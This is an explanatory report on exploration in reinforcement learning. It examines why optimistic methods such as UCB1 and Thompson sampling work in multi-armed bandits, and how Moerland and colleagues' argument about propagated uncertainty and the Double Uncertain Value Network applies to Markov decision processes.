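# Why optimism about uncertain values works in bandits and transfers poorly to reinforcement learning

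## The exploration problem and the argument in five premises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Nobody tells the program the right answers, so it has to try things, and each time it tries something unfamiliar it gives up a chance to do something it already has reason to think is good. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) illustrates it with a newcomer to a city who has found a favourite restaurant after some trial and error. Going back there is exploitation, and trying somewhere else is exploration. The newcomer will miss many good dinners by exploring too much, but may never find a better restaurant without exploring at all.

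One answer is optimism, which means rating each option as highly as the evidence still allows and then picking the one with the highest rating. A restaurant where you have had one decent meal might be excellent, so you go back. After twenty decent meals, it is unlikely to turn out much better than decent. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the general principle as identifying the environments that are consistent with the data so far, then taking the decision that would be best in the most favourable of them.

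Optimism works well for problems as simple as the restaurant one. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) tried to explain why it had spread so little beyond them. Their explanation depends on how a learner estimates an action's value, so the definitions come first.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define it as a repeated choice among k actions ("arms"), each of which gives a numerical reward drawn from its own fixed probability distribution. Their other example is a doctor who chooses among experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients, where the reward is the patient's survival or well-being. The value of an arm is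 its mean reward. A learner that knew these values could always choose the best arm, but it doesn't know them and has to estimate them. The simplest estimate is the average of an arm's past rewards, which converges to the true value as the arm is tried more often, by the law of large numbers. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds to the bandit problem a state that actions can change. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with an online shop that shows advertisements to customers. In the bandit version, each customer sees one advertisement, buys or doesn't, and leaves. In the sequential version, the customer stays, and after each advertisement may add the product to the cart, keep browsing or check out. The state includes the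 contents of the cart and the customer's willingness to keep shopping, and each advertisement changes them. The shop collects its profit only at checkout, so a poor advertisement at the start can lose the shop a sale several steps later.

Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over rewards, and a distribution over starting states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues assume that these distributions stay the same over time, so anything that changes during learning is on the learner's side.

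A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards that follows an action, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 give a return of 2, although their plain sum is 12.

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. If π is optimal, this value is Q*(s,a), the highest that any policy can achieve from that state and action. In a bandit nothing follows the reward, so the action value is just the arm's mean. In an MDP the value of an action in a given state depends on the later policy. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a small grid that has a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100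 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge. Stepping onto that path is the best move if the learner will walk straight from then on, but a poor one if it will keep taking a random step one time in ten. A learner that takes its own random steps into account settles on a longer path away from the edge.

### The Bellman equation and the one-step target

The return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

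Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′,a′) ]

Here r is the reward for taking a in s, s′ is the state that comes next, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E is the average over everything that can vary: rewards, next states and next actions. For optimal values the best next action replaces the policy's choice:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ], with the maximum taken over a′.

Moerland and colleagues consider only deterministic environments, where s and a determine both r and s′, so they average over a′ alone.

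Both equations relate true values, and a learner has only estimates, written Q without a superscript. After a single step, though, it has seen r and s′, and it can compute r + γQ(s′,a′). This is the one-step target. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses Q(s′,a′) for the action a′ that the learner takes next. Q-learning instead uses the largest Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′. Both targets combine an observed reward with an estimated value.

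Sutton and Barto explain the idea with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office and predicts a 30-minute journey. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes. Counting minutes as rewards, with no discount, the one-step target for the original prediction is 5 + 35 = 40. The journey ends up taking 43 minutes. Monte Carlo methods learn from the actual return, so they would use 43, but only after the driver got home. The one-step target is available at the car, but its accuracy depends on the driver's estimate of how long a rainy drive takes. If that estimate changed by next month, the same walk to the car would give a different target.

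Methods of this kind "learn a guess from a guess", in Sutton and Barto's words, which is called bootstrapping. Statisticians use the word for a different method. They draw many new data sets from the original one, at random and with replacement, recompute an estimate on each, and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) combines the two in a neural network with several output "heads". Each head learns from targets that contain its own estimate of the next value, and in the basic design the heads also learn from different resamples of the data. In this report, "bootstrapping" by itself means learning from a learned value, and "the statistical bootstrap" means resampling.

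### Exploring at random

The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions while its estimates are rough. The usual rule is ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Textbooks differ on how to draw the random action. Sutton and Barto draw it from all the actions, including the greedy one, whereas *Learning to Play* (2026) excludes the greedy one. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time under the first convention and 90% under the second.

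Even a little randomness helps. Sutton and Barto ran greedy and ε-greedy learners on 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten arms each, for 1,000 steps. The purely greedy learner found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of that arm were disappointing and it never went back. Its average reward was about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. With ε = 0.1 the learner usually found the best arm, but it could never play it more than 91% of the time, because it kept picking at random one time in ten.

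Exploration of this sort is undirected. In a paper from the early 1990s, Thrun and Moller used the word for exploration that "happens by chance" and complained that random actions waste time in regions the learner already knows well. An ε-greedy learner uses only the ranking of its estimates. In a table in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), the action with the lower estimated reward is chosen 5% of the time, whether the two estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1.

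Moerland and colleagues are more concerned that ε-greedy also ignores how uncertain each value estimate is. They imagine two actions with estimated values of 0 and 2, where the learner's beliefs about each value form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then they widen the curve for the lower action to a standard deviation of 5, so that it might well be the better action. This doesn't change how an ε-greedy learner behaves. Thompson sampling, which draws one value per action from the learner's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw, picks the lower action about 8% of the time when its standard deviation is 1 and about 35% when it is 5. A learner that stores only one number per action cannot distinguish an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times with poor results.

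### The five premises

Uncertainty is useful in bandits, so it seems natural to use it in reinforcement learning in general. The relevant kind is parametric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about an expected value due to limited data. Under a given policy, Q^π(s,a) is a single fixed number, but the learner estimates it from finitely many samples, so Moerland and colleagues treat the estimate as a random variable. Their argument about what goes wrong is one dense paragraph that can be separated into five premises.

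1. In a bandit each action pays from a fixed distribution, so learning its value is ordinary supervised learning.
2. In reinforcement learning the target moves, and it contains a value that is itself uncertain.
3. Repeating an action should therefore not make the learner certain of its value while it is still unsure what to do next.
4. Standard estimates of parametric uncertainty miss this.
5. This is why researchers have applied optimism only sparsely to reinforcement learning.

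In premise 1, supervised learning means fitting predictions to labeled examples. The learner pulls an arm, the reward serves as the label, and the arm's value is its average label. The premise covers only the estimate for a given arm, not the choice of which arm to pull. This restriction matters because Sutton and Barto open their chapter on bandits by distinguishing rewards, which evaluate the action taken, from supervised labels, which give the correct action regardless of what the learner did.

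Premise 2 combines two objections. Moerland and colleagues call the distribution of targets "highly non-stationary", meaning that it shifts during learning. It shifts because both the value in the target and the policy that picks a′ change as the learner updates them. They also object that a target like r + γQ(s′,a′) treats Q(s′,a′) as known when it is an estimate. Freezing the policy and the stored values would stop the shift, but Q(s′,a′) would still be an estimate from limited data.

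Premise 3 is, in the original wording, that "the state-action value certainty depends on the future policy certainty". In the city example, the newcomer now chooses a district first and then a restaurant in it. After fifty bus rides to the harbour, the newcomer knows the length of the ride to the minute. The value of an evening there is still very uncertain, because it depends on where the newcomer eats, and a dozen restaurants are untried. Another bus ride won't reduce that uncertainty. Moerland and colleagues name Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, as the only ones to have made this point before them.

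Premise 4 is about the methods a researcher would try first, which compute what Moerland and colleagues call local uncertainty. These methods use only the data for one state and action, treat each target as an ordinary label, and give lower uncertainty as the labels accumulate. If the newcomer's guess about harbour restaurants never changes, fifty rides produce fifty nearly identical targets, and the local calculation gives almost no uncertainty for a number that is still mostly a guess. Global, or propagated, uncertainty also includes the uncertainty of the later values. To compute it, a method has to pass that uncertainty back from s′ to s through the Bellman equation, much as it already passes back the values themselves.

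Premises 1 to 4 concern estimation, meaning what a target contains and how sure a learner should be after seeing many targets. Mathematics can settle much of this, as can experiments on small MDPs where the true values are known. Premise 5 is a causal claim about what researchers did and why. It is stated as a belief ("We believe this is due to"), with no survey of the field to support it. It claims both that optimism is sparsely used and that the difficulty in premises 2 to 4 is the reason. Testing the first claim means looking at which exploration methods people use and deciding which count as optimistic, since Moerland and colleagues discuss Thompson sampling under the heading of optimism alongside methods that add an explicit bonus. Testing the second means comparing that difficulty with other possible reasons. Osband and colleagues had written a year earlier that optimistic methods which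 learn efficiently in complex domains were computationally intractable outside some deterministic cases. Intractability could explain the sparse use even if every standard estimate of uncertainty were sound, so someone could accept premises 1 to 4 in full and still reject premise 5.

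## Why optimism works in bandits

According to Premise 1, optimism works in bandits because the payoffs are fixed. Fixed payoffs let the learner calculate how far an arm's observed average is likely to be from its true value. One way to check the premise is to look for steps in an optimistic rule's proof that would fail if the payoffs changed.

### The UCB1 rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced the best-known rule of this kind, UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"). It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner pulls every arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the largest index, which is

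x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm, and t is the total number of pulls across all arms. The square root is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and grows very slowly while the learner pulls other arms.

Suppose that after 100 pulls, UCB1 has pulled arm A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and arm B 20 times, with an average of 0.45. The bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the indices are 0.94 and 1.13, and UCB1 pulls B next. (No true mean can exceed 1, but UCB1 uses the index only to rank the arms.) If t and both averages stayed the same, UCB1 would pull B 19 more times before returning to A, because B's index would fall just below A's at 39 pulls.

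### Why regret grows only logarithmically

An optimistic learner can't overrate an arm for long. If it pulls an arm because the index is too high, it gets a new sample from that arm, and the interval that inflated the index shrinks. A learner that underrates an arm stops pulling it and so gets no more data to correct the estimate. This is how the purely greedy learner in Sutton and Barto's experiment got stuck.

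Auer and colleagues use this idea to bound the number of times UCB1 pulls a worse arm. The arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean. The proof has four steps.

1. Each pull of the worse arm costs Δ on average, so the regret is the sum, over all worse arms, of Δ times the expected number of pulls. This step needs actions that don't alter later choices. If a bad pull also left the learner with worse options afterwards, it would cost more than Δ.
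2. When UCB1 pulls the worse arm, that arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's. This can happen only if the best arm's average is too low by at least its bonus, or the worse arm's average is too high by at least its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is more than half of Δ. This is plain arithmetic, but it needs fixed payoffs, since it compares each average with a single true mean.
3. Averages that are this misleading are rare. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, the average of n rewards is too high by u or more with probability at most e^(−2nu²), and the same goes for too low. Putting the bonus in place of u gives t⁻⁴. The learner's earlier rewards influence how often it has pulled each arm, so the proof adds up this probability over every possible pair of counts. Over all time, the total comes to at most π²/3, or about 3.3 pulls. This step needs fixed payoffs and, in the textbook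 version of the inequality, independent samples.
4. The bonus can exceed half of Δ only while n is below 8 ln t / Δ². Every pull made for this reason raises n by one, so these pulls run out. This step needs fixed payoffs, because old rewards have to remain good evidence. It also needs actions that don't alter later choices, because the learner must be able to pull the same arm again straight away.

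After T plays, UCB1 has pulled the worse arm at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average. If the true means of A and B are 0.60 and 0.45, this bound is about 3,280 pulls of B in the first 10,000 plays and about 4,920 in the first million, so a hundred times as many plays raises it by only half. The constants are loose, and for the first 100 plays the bound is larger than the number of plays.

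With ε fixed at 0.1, an ε-greedy learner would choose B at random at least 50,000 times in a million plays. *Multi-arm Bandits Part 2*, a lecture from McGill University, shows that the learner's regret grows linearly with time, because it loses at least ε times the average gap on every step. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for broad families of payoff distributions, no strategy that does well on the whole family can have regret that grows more slowly than logarithmically.

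Of the three assumptions, independence matters least. Auer and colleagues remark that rewards may be dependent, both across arms and within a single arm. The proof requires only that an arm's expected next reward be the same whatever its past rewards were.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, needs no explicit bonus because random draws from the learner's beliefs make it explore. If rewards are 0 or 1 and every mean is equally plausible at the start, the belief about the mean of an arm with S successes and F failures is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1.

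In the example above, arm A would have 48 successes in 80 pulls and arm B 9 in 20. B's draw beats A's about 11% of the time, so Thompson sampling explores B much less here than UCB1, which would be certain to pull B next and would pull it 18 more times in a row if the averages held. As results for B come in, its distribution narrows and its draw beats A's less often, unless B turns out to be good.

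Whether Thompson sampling counts as optimism depends partly on the definition, because a draw can fall below the arm's average as easily as above it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) note that lowering an estimate has no obvious benefit for exploration. They tried a version that never scores an arm below its average, and it had only slightly less regret. Their explanation is that with many arms, the winning draw is usually above its arm's average anyway.

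### Payoffs that depend on features

In real applications, the situation usually changes from one choice to the next. A website, for example, has different visitors, and an article that suits one may bore another. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features of the situation before each choice, and the payoff depends on both the features and the action. This is still a one-step problem, because the choice doesn't affect which visitor comes next.

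Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, extended the confidence bound to this setting with an algorithm called LinUCB. It assumes that an arm's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the features, xᵀθ, where x is the list of features and θ an unknown list of weights for that arm. The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero, and chooses the arm with the largest value of

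xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The matrix A is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over each time the learner chose this arm, and α sets the amount of exploration. If the only feature is a constant 1, A is n + 1 and the bonus is α/√(n + 1), much like UCB1's. With more features, the bonus depends on the visitor. If the site has shown an article to ten thousand pensioners and no teenagers, the bonus is small for the next pensioner and large for the next teenager.

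Payoffs are still fixed in this model, but now in the sense that θ must stay the same. The features can change in any way from visit to visit.

### How well it works in practice

Auer and colleagues compared their rules in simulation on seven bandits with two or ten arms, over 100,000 plays and 100 runs. They replaced UCB1 with a variant that estimates each arm's variance, which did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every test but has no proven bound. However, ε-greedy with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/t usually did best. They gave this rule the true gap between the two best arms, which a real learner wouldn't know, and searched for a good setting of its other parameter on each problem. Its performance worsened quickly when that parameter was poorly set. Random exploration can therefore match optimism in a bandit if tuned well, but optimism has the practical advantage of needing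 much less tuning.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the task of choosing which news article to feature on Yahoo's front page. In May 2009 the site showed a random sample of visitors an article chosen uniformly at random from the current pool, and logged whether they clicked. Li and colleagues evaluated each algorithm by replaying this log. Whenever the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result. They discarded all other visits. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million events from one day and ran it once on about 36 million events from a later week.

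They also split the traffic into a "learning" part, where the algorithm explored, and a "deployment" part, where the site showed the article with the highest current estimate. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice.

| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no user features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
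| UCB, no user features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, user features | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, user features | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |

The paper's headline result is that LinUCB gets 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy rule that ignores user features. Most of that increase comes from the features, since ε-greedy with the same features gains 10.8%. Optimism adds about 1.5% on top of that in deployment when the algorithms learn from all the data. It helps much more where data are scarce or where exploration itself reduces clicks. It adds about 10% in deployment when the algorithms learn from 1% of the data, and 26% in the learning part of the traffic.

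Chapelle and Li found a similar pattern in display advertising. They used real page visits and 66,373 real advertisements, but simulated the clicks from a known model so that they could calculate regret exactly. Over four days, the best version of Thompson sampling lost 3.72% compared with perfect choices, and the best version of LinUCB lost 4.14%. A greedy learner, which always showed the advertisement with the highest estimate, lost 5.00%, and random choice lost 31.95%. Learning click rates without deliberate exploration therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy learner did so well because the changing mix of visitors led it to show different advertisements anyway.

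Thompson sampling had a clearer advantage over a UCB rule when feedback arrived late. In a simulation with ten items and a million steps, Thompson sampling's regret was 9,105 with immediate feedback, compared with 24,145 for UCB. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 steps, its regret was 59,256, compared with 226,220 for UCB. Without new data, UCB keeps making the same choice, so it repeats a mistake for the whole batch, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices across items. Thompson sampling also performed best on 34 million events from the Yahoo front page when feedback was delayed by an hour.

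These experiments support the claim that optimism works in bandits, but they can't show how much its success depends on fixed payoffs. The replay method is valid only if visits are independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes as approximately reasonable for the Yahoo data. The log also records each visit as a separate event. If a dull article made someone less likely to come back the next day, the click rate would not reflect it.

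### Failures with fixed payoffs

If fixed payoffs explained the success completely, optimism should work in every bandit that has them. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found a very small one where it does badly. Each arm is a pair of known numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with the same two unknown weights for every arm. The true weights are 1 and 0. One version of the problem has these arms:

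- the best arm, (1, 0), which pays 1 on average
- a near-copy of it, (0.99, 0.02), which pays 0.99
- a poor arm, (0, 1), which pays 0

The near-copy would be the better choice if the unknown second weight were above 0.5, so the learner has to rule this out. Each pull of the poor arm measures that weight directly and adds 1 to the regret. Each pull of the near-copy adds only 0.01, but its reward includes the weight multiplied by 0.02, so the learner needs 2,500 pulls to learn as much as it would from one pull of the poor arm. Those 2,500 pulls add 25 to the regret.

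An optimistic learner nevertheless gets most of its information about the second weight from the near-copy. It pulls the poor arm only while that arm might be the best, so it stops once it is confident that the second weight is below 1. It must then use the near-copy to lower its upper bound on the weight from 1 to 0.5. Thompson sampling has the same problem, because the poor arm soon stops having the highest sampled value. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that moving the near-copy closer to the best arm can make the regret of any standard optimistic algorithm exceed the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

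That result is about the long run. Both methods are close to the best possible on the hardest problem of a given size, so it is no reason to abandon them in ordinary use. But the weakness also shows up in simulation. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) compares several algorithms on the same three-arm problem, and its new methods have much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling. One of them does about as well as information-directed sampling, a method that weighs the expected regret of a pull against the information it would give.

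Neural networks cause a different problem. By Premise 1, learning an arm's value is ordinary supervised learning, so methods that estimate uncertainty well in supervised learning ought to work in bandits too. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested this in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* by running Thompson sampling with many approximations to a network's posterior, meaning its distribution over weights given the data. They turned standard data sets into contextual bandits, such as deciding whether to eat a mushroom given its description, and repeated each experiment 50 times. For most of these data sets, the reward was a fixed function of the features and the action, so the targets had no noise.

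Several well-regarded methods did worse than a plain greedy network, which has no uncertainty estimate. Riquelme and colleagues ranked about fifty versions of the algorithms on each problem, and random choice came last at 51. The greedy network had an average rank of 28.7, compared with 39.8 for Bayes by Backprop, which learns a separate bell curve for every weight, and 47 for a related method. A linear model with an exactly computed posterior had the best average, 13.9, even though a linear model fits some of these problems poorly. NeuralLinear, a hybrid that computes an exact linear posterior on top of features learned by a network, averaged 22 with default settings and 17.4 after tuning.

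Riquelme and colleagues blame slow convergence. In supervised learning, a model can train until its uncertainty estimates settle, but a bandit learner has to act after a few training steps. They tested this with a linear model, where they could calculate the exact solution that Bayes by Backprop was supposed to reach. More training between choices lowered regret, but never to the level of the exact solution. The amount of training mattered far more than the quality of the approximation.

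In bandits, unlike in supervised learning, poor uncertainty estimates also create a feedback loop, because they lead to poor choices, which determine what data the learner sees next. The learner can get stuck on one mediocre action and collect so much data about it that its estimates look accurate for everything it has seen. To test for this, Riquelme and colleagues designed a "wheel" problem with a safe action that gives an average reward of 1.2 and rare situations in which some other action gives a reward of 50. Greedy networks and an ensemble trained with the statistical bootstrap mostly chose the safe action. NeuralLinear had almost ten times less regret.

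Researchers have since tried other ways to get the posterior. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) revisits the comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which draw samples from a posterior by a long random walk. *PFN-TS* (2026) uses prior-data fitted networks, which other researchers had already trained on many artificial data sets to make approximately Bayesian predictions for a new one. *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also starts from a pretrained model. Pretraining is a natural response to the diagnosis of slow convergence because a pretrained model needs little or no training between choices.

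### What happens when payoffs change

UCB1 works poorly if an arm's payoff changes late. While an arm goes unplayed, its bonus grows with the square root of ln t. If the learner stopped playing an arm at play 10,000, the arm's bonus would be only 10% larger by play 69,000. If the arm became excellent in the meantime, the learner might not try it again for a very long time, and its average would still include all the old rewards.

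Giving less weight to old data can fix the stale average, but *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows that another difficulty remains. In its example, a player chooses between two coins and wins a dollar for heads. One coin is known to land heads 99% of the time. The other comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that someone swaps it for a new one from the bag. The player should stick with the known coin. But almost half the time, Thompson sampling draws a value of 1 for the bag coin, which is higher than 0.99, so it tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents per step instead of 99. With many such coins, and a bag in which only 1% always land heads, it earns less than 2 cents per step.

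The learner in this example knows about the swapping and always has the right probability for the coin in front of it, but it gives up reward for information that will almost certainly be useless one step later. Liu and colleagues instead propose predictive sampling, in which the learner samples a plausible sequence of future rewards and picks the action that would look best now if it knew that sequence. This is the same as Thompson sampling when payoffs are fixed, but when payoffs change, the learner no longer gives up reward for information that will soon be out of date.

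UCB1 would do well with the two coins. It would treat the bag coin as an arm that pays about 50 cents on average, which is nearly true whatever the previous tosses were, and soon drop it. Very fast changes in payoff average out, but UCB1 does badly when payoffs change slowly enough that an arm's past average is a bad guide to its future.

Bandit learning is possible even with no assumptions about the payoffs. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, treats rewards that follow no statistical law, and Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys regret bounds that hold for any assignment of rewards to arms. These guarantees are weaker, because regret grows roughly with the square root of time instead of its logarithm, and it is measured against the best single arm in hindsight, which may not be very good if the arms keep changing.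 The algorithms must also choose at random, because an opponent who knew that a learner was using UCB1 could predict each choice and set that arm's reward to zero.

Premise 1 is therefore right that UCB1's logarithmic guarantee requires fixed payoffs, or at least a constant expected payoff. This condition is not enough to make optimism efficient when one arm carries information about another, or to make a neural network's uncertainty estimates usable. In the original wording of the premise, Moerland and colleagues also call bandits "one-step decision problems". The proof relies separately on this one-step structure, because it counts only the chosen arm's gap as the loss from each mistake and assumes the learner can return immediately to an arm it is unsure about.

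Even a small step away from that assumption was difficult. *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 1998) gave bounds that allowed payoffs to depend "to some extent" on earlier pulls. In their 2002 paper, Auer and colleagues considered slot machines where each machine's payoff changes every time it is played and otherwise stays the same. The Gittins index is a classical method for choosing among such machines, but for the undiscounted rewards in their setting it requires knowing in advance how each machine's payoffs develop. Auer and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their techniques would extend to a learner that had to find this out.

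## Uncertainty about an average and variation in returns

UCB1's bonus measures uncertainty about an arm's mean reward, so it shrinks as the learner pulls the arm, however much or little the rewards vary. The variation in the rewards is a separate quantity, and Moerland and colleagues proposed that a learner in a deterministic environment should be optimistic about both. Whether this is sensible depends on where the variation comes from.

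### What more data can reduce

Suppose the return from an action has mean Q and standard deviation σ, and the learner has n independent samples of it. The average of those samples will typically miss Q by about σ/√n. This is the parametric uncertainty, and it falls towards zero as n grows. The return uncertainty is σ. Collecting more samples improves the estimate of σ but doesn't reduce σ. With σ = 5, the typical error of the average is 0.5 after 100 samples and 0.05 after 10,000, but a single return still typically differs from the mean by about 5. Many researchers call these two kinds of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric, respectively.

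A learner tosses a fair coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After a million tosses, it knows the mean to within about 0.0005, so it has practically no parametric uncertainty. The next toss is still as unpredictable as the first, with a standard deviation of 0.5. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) plots the belief about the mean and the distribution of outcomes for a coin like this. With more tosses, the belief narrows to a spike at 0.5, while the distribution of outcomes settles into two spikes, at 0 and 1.

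An untried action that always returns 3 is the opposite case. Its returns don't vary, but the learner has no data on them. The formula σ/√n is undefined when n = 0, so the parametric uncertainty depends on what the learner assumed at the start. If the learner knows that the return is constant, one try removes all of this uncertainty.

### Variation that the learner causes

In an MDP, returns can vary even if the environment is deterministic, because the learner's policy may be random. Suppose the newcomer in the city example can take the bus to the harbour, where one restaurant is always worth 10 and another always 0, or go to the market square, where the only restaurant is always worth 6. At the harbour, the newcomer picks a restaurant by tossing a coin. After 1,000 harbour evenings the average is 5, give or take 0.16, so there is very little parametric uncertainty about the harbour's value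 under this policy, but the standard deviation of the returns from individual evenings is 5. A newcomer who compares only the averages will go to the square and never get more than 6.

Moerland and colleagues defend optimism about returns for cases like this. The learner can turn a mixture of good and bad returns into good ones by changing its policy, and the best available return is the one that matters in a deterministic environment. Using Thompson sampling from a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, the newcomer would go to the harbour on about 42% of evenings. As the newcomer learned to avoid the bad restaurant, the curve would move up and narrow around 10.

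If the harbour has one restaurant instead of two, and its cook is brilliant on a random half of the nights and hopeless on the others, the returns have the same distribution as before. But the newcomer can't influence them, and each trip there returns 1 less on average than going to the square. Moerland and colleagues therefore withdraw the defence for stochastic environments. They write that in such environments the learner should act on the expectation of the additional noise, so that it doesn't stay optimistic about something it can't influence.

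### The Double Uncertain Value Network

Their Double Uncertain Value Network estimates both kinds of uncertainty. It estimates parametric uncertainty with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on after training, each random subset, or mask, gives a slightly different prediction, and the method uses the spread of these predictions to measure parametric uncertainty.

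For return uncertainty, the network outputs a bell curve for each action, with mean μ(s,a) and standard deviation σ(s,a). Each has its own one-step target:

- for μ(s,a), the target is r + γμ(s′,a′)
- for σ(s,a), the target is γσ(s′,a′)

The target for σ omits the reward because a deterministic reward adds no spread. To choose an action, the learner draws a dropout mask, computes the bell curves and applies Thompson sampling to them, so both kinds of uncertainty affect the choice. Moerland and colleagues compared this learner with one that used only dropout and one that used only the bell curves.

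The target for σ leaves out part of the variation it is meant to capture. Each of the two harbour restaurants has a fixed value, so σ(s′,a′) is 0 for both, and the target for the bus ride is also 0. The true standard deviation is 5, entirely because the restaurants' means differ, and the target ignores that difference. In a deterministic environment where every episode ends, repeated updates would take σ to zero everywhere, however random the policy was. Any σ above zero during learning is left over from the network's starting values. Moerland and colleagues also tried training on random draws from the next state's bell curve, which should capture the missing variation, and they report comparable results without showing them.

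### Results on chains and Gym tasks

The main test was a chain of N states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the learner one state along, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is 1, at the far end. Moerland and colleagues picked the correct action at random for each state, so that the learner couldn't succeed by repeating one action. A learner that acts at random fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before its first success. That is 511 failures for a chain of 10 states and more than 10²⁹ for a chain of 100.

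Over five repetitions, all three uncertainty-based methods learned and the combined one did best, while ε-greedy with ε = 0.05 never learned, even on the shortest chain. At length 100 they all struggled but still found the reward occasionally, so Moerland and colleagues suspected unstable learning more than poor exploration. On an easier chain, where the correct action is the same in every state, ε-greedy learned too, because a neural network easily generalises across states. The other methods still beat it, especially on longer chains.

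The exploration in these results must come from the width that the bell curves start with, because variation in returns can't explain it. Until the learner first reaches the end of the chain, every return it sees is 0, so an accurate return distribution would have almost no spread. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, explain how this works. An action that ends the episode has a target with almost no spread, so its curve narrows quickly. The curves along the correct path stay wide for longer, because each one's target includes the still-wide curve of the next state. This remaining width is more like parametric uncertainty passed back from later states than like variation in returns.

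The 2018 paper also removed dropout. Its learner chose the action with the highest mean plus roughly two standard deviations, and consistently solved the random chain of length 100 over ten repetitions. In these runs, ε-greedy did learn the shortest chain, but slowly. The return-based methods also beat ε-greedy on FrozenLake, a small grid task, but only after the experimenters removed the slipping that normally makes it stochastic.

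The 2017 paper's other tests used standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, and the differences there were small. The uncertainty-based methods learned all the tasks. ε-greedy was a bit unstable on CartPole and LunarLander but generally did reasonably well. Moerland and colleagues thought exploration was too easy in these tasks to show differences between the methods. They also warned that undirected exploration can be better where rewards come quickly, because it starts exploiting sooner. With five repetitions per task, small differences wouldn't mean much.

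### Does dropout measure parametric uncertainty?

Osband and colleagues argue that the spread of predictions from dropout with a fixed rate does not shrink as data accumulates. If you copied every data point a thousand times, the average training loss would be the same, so the network would end up with the same weights and the same spread of predictions. If those copies were new observations, parametric uncertainty should have shrunk a great deal.

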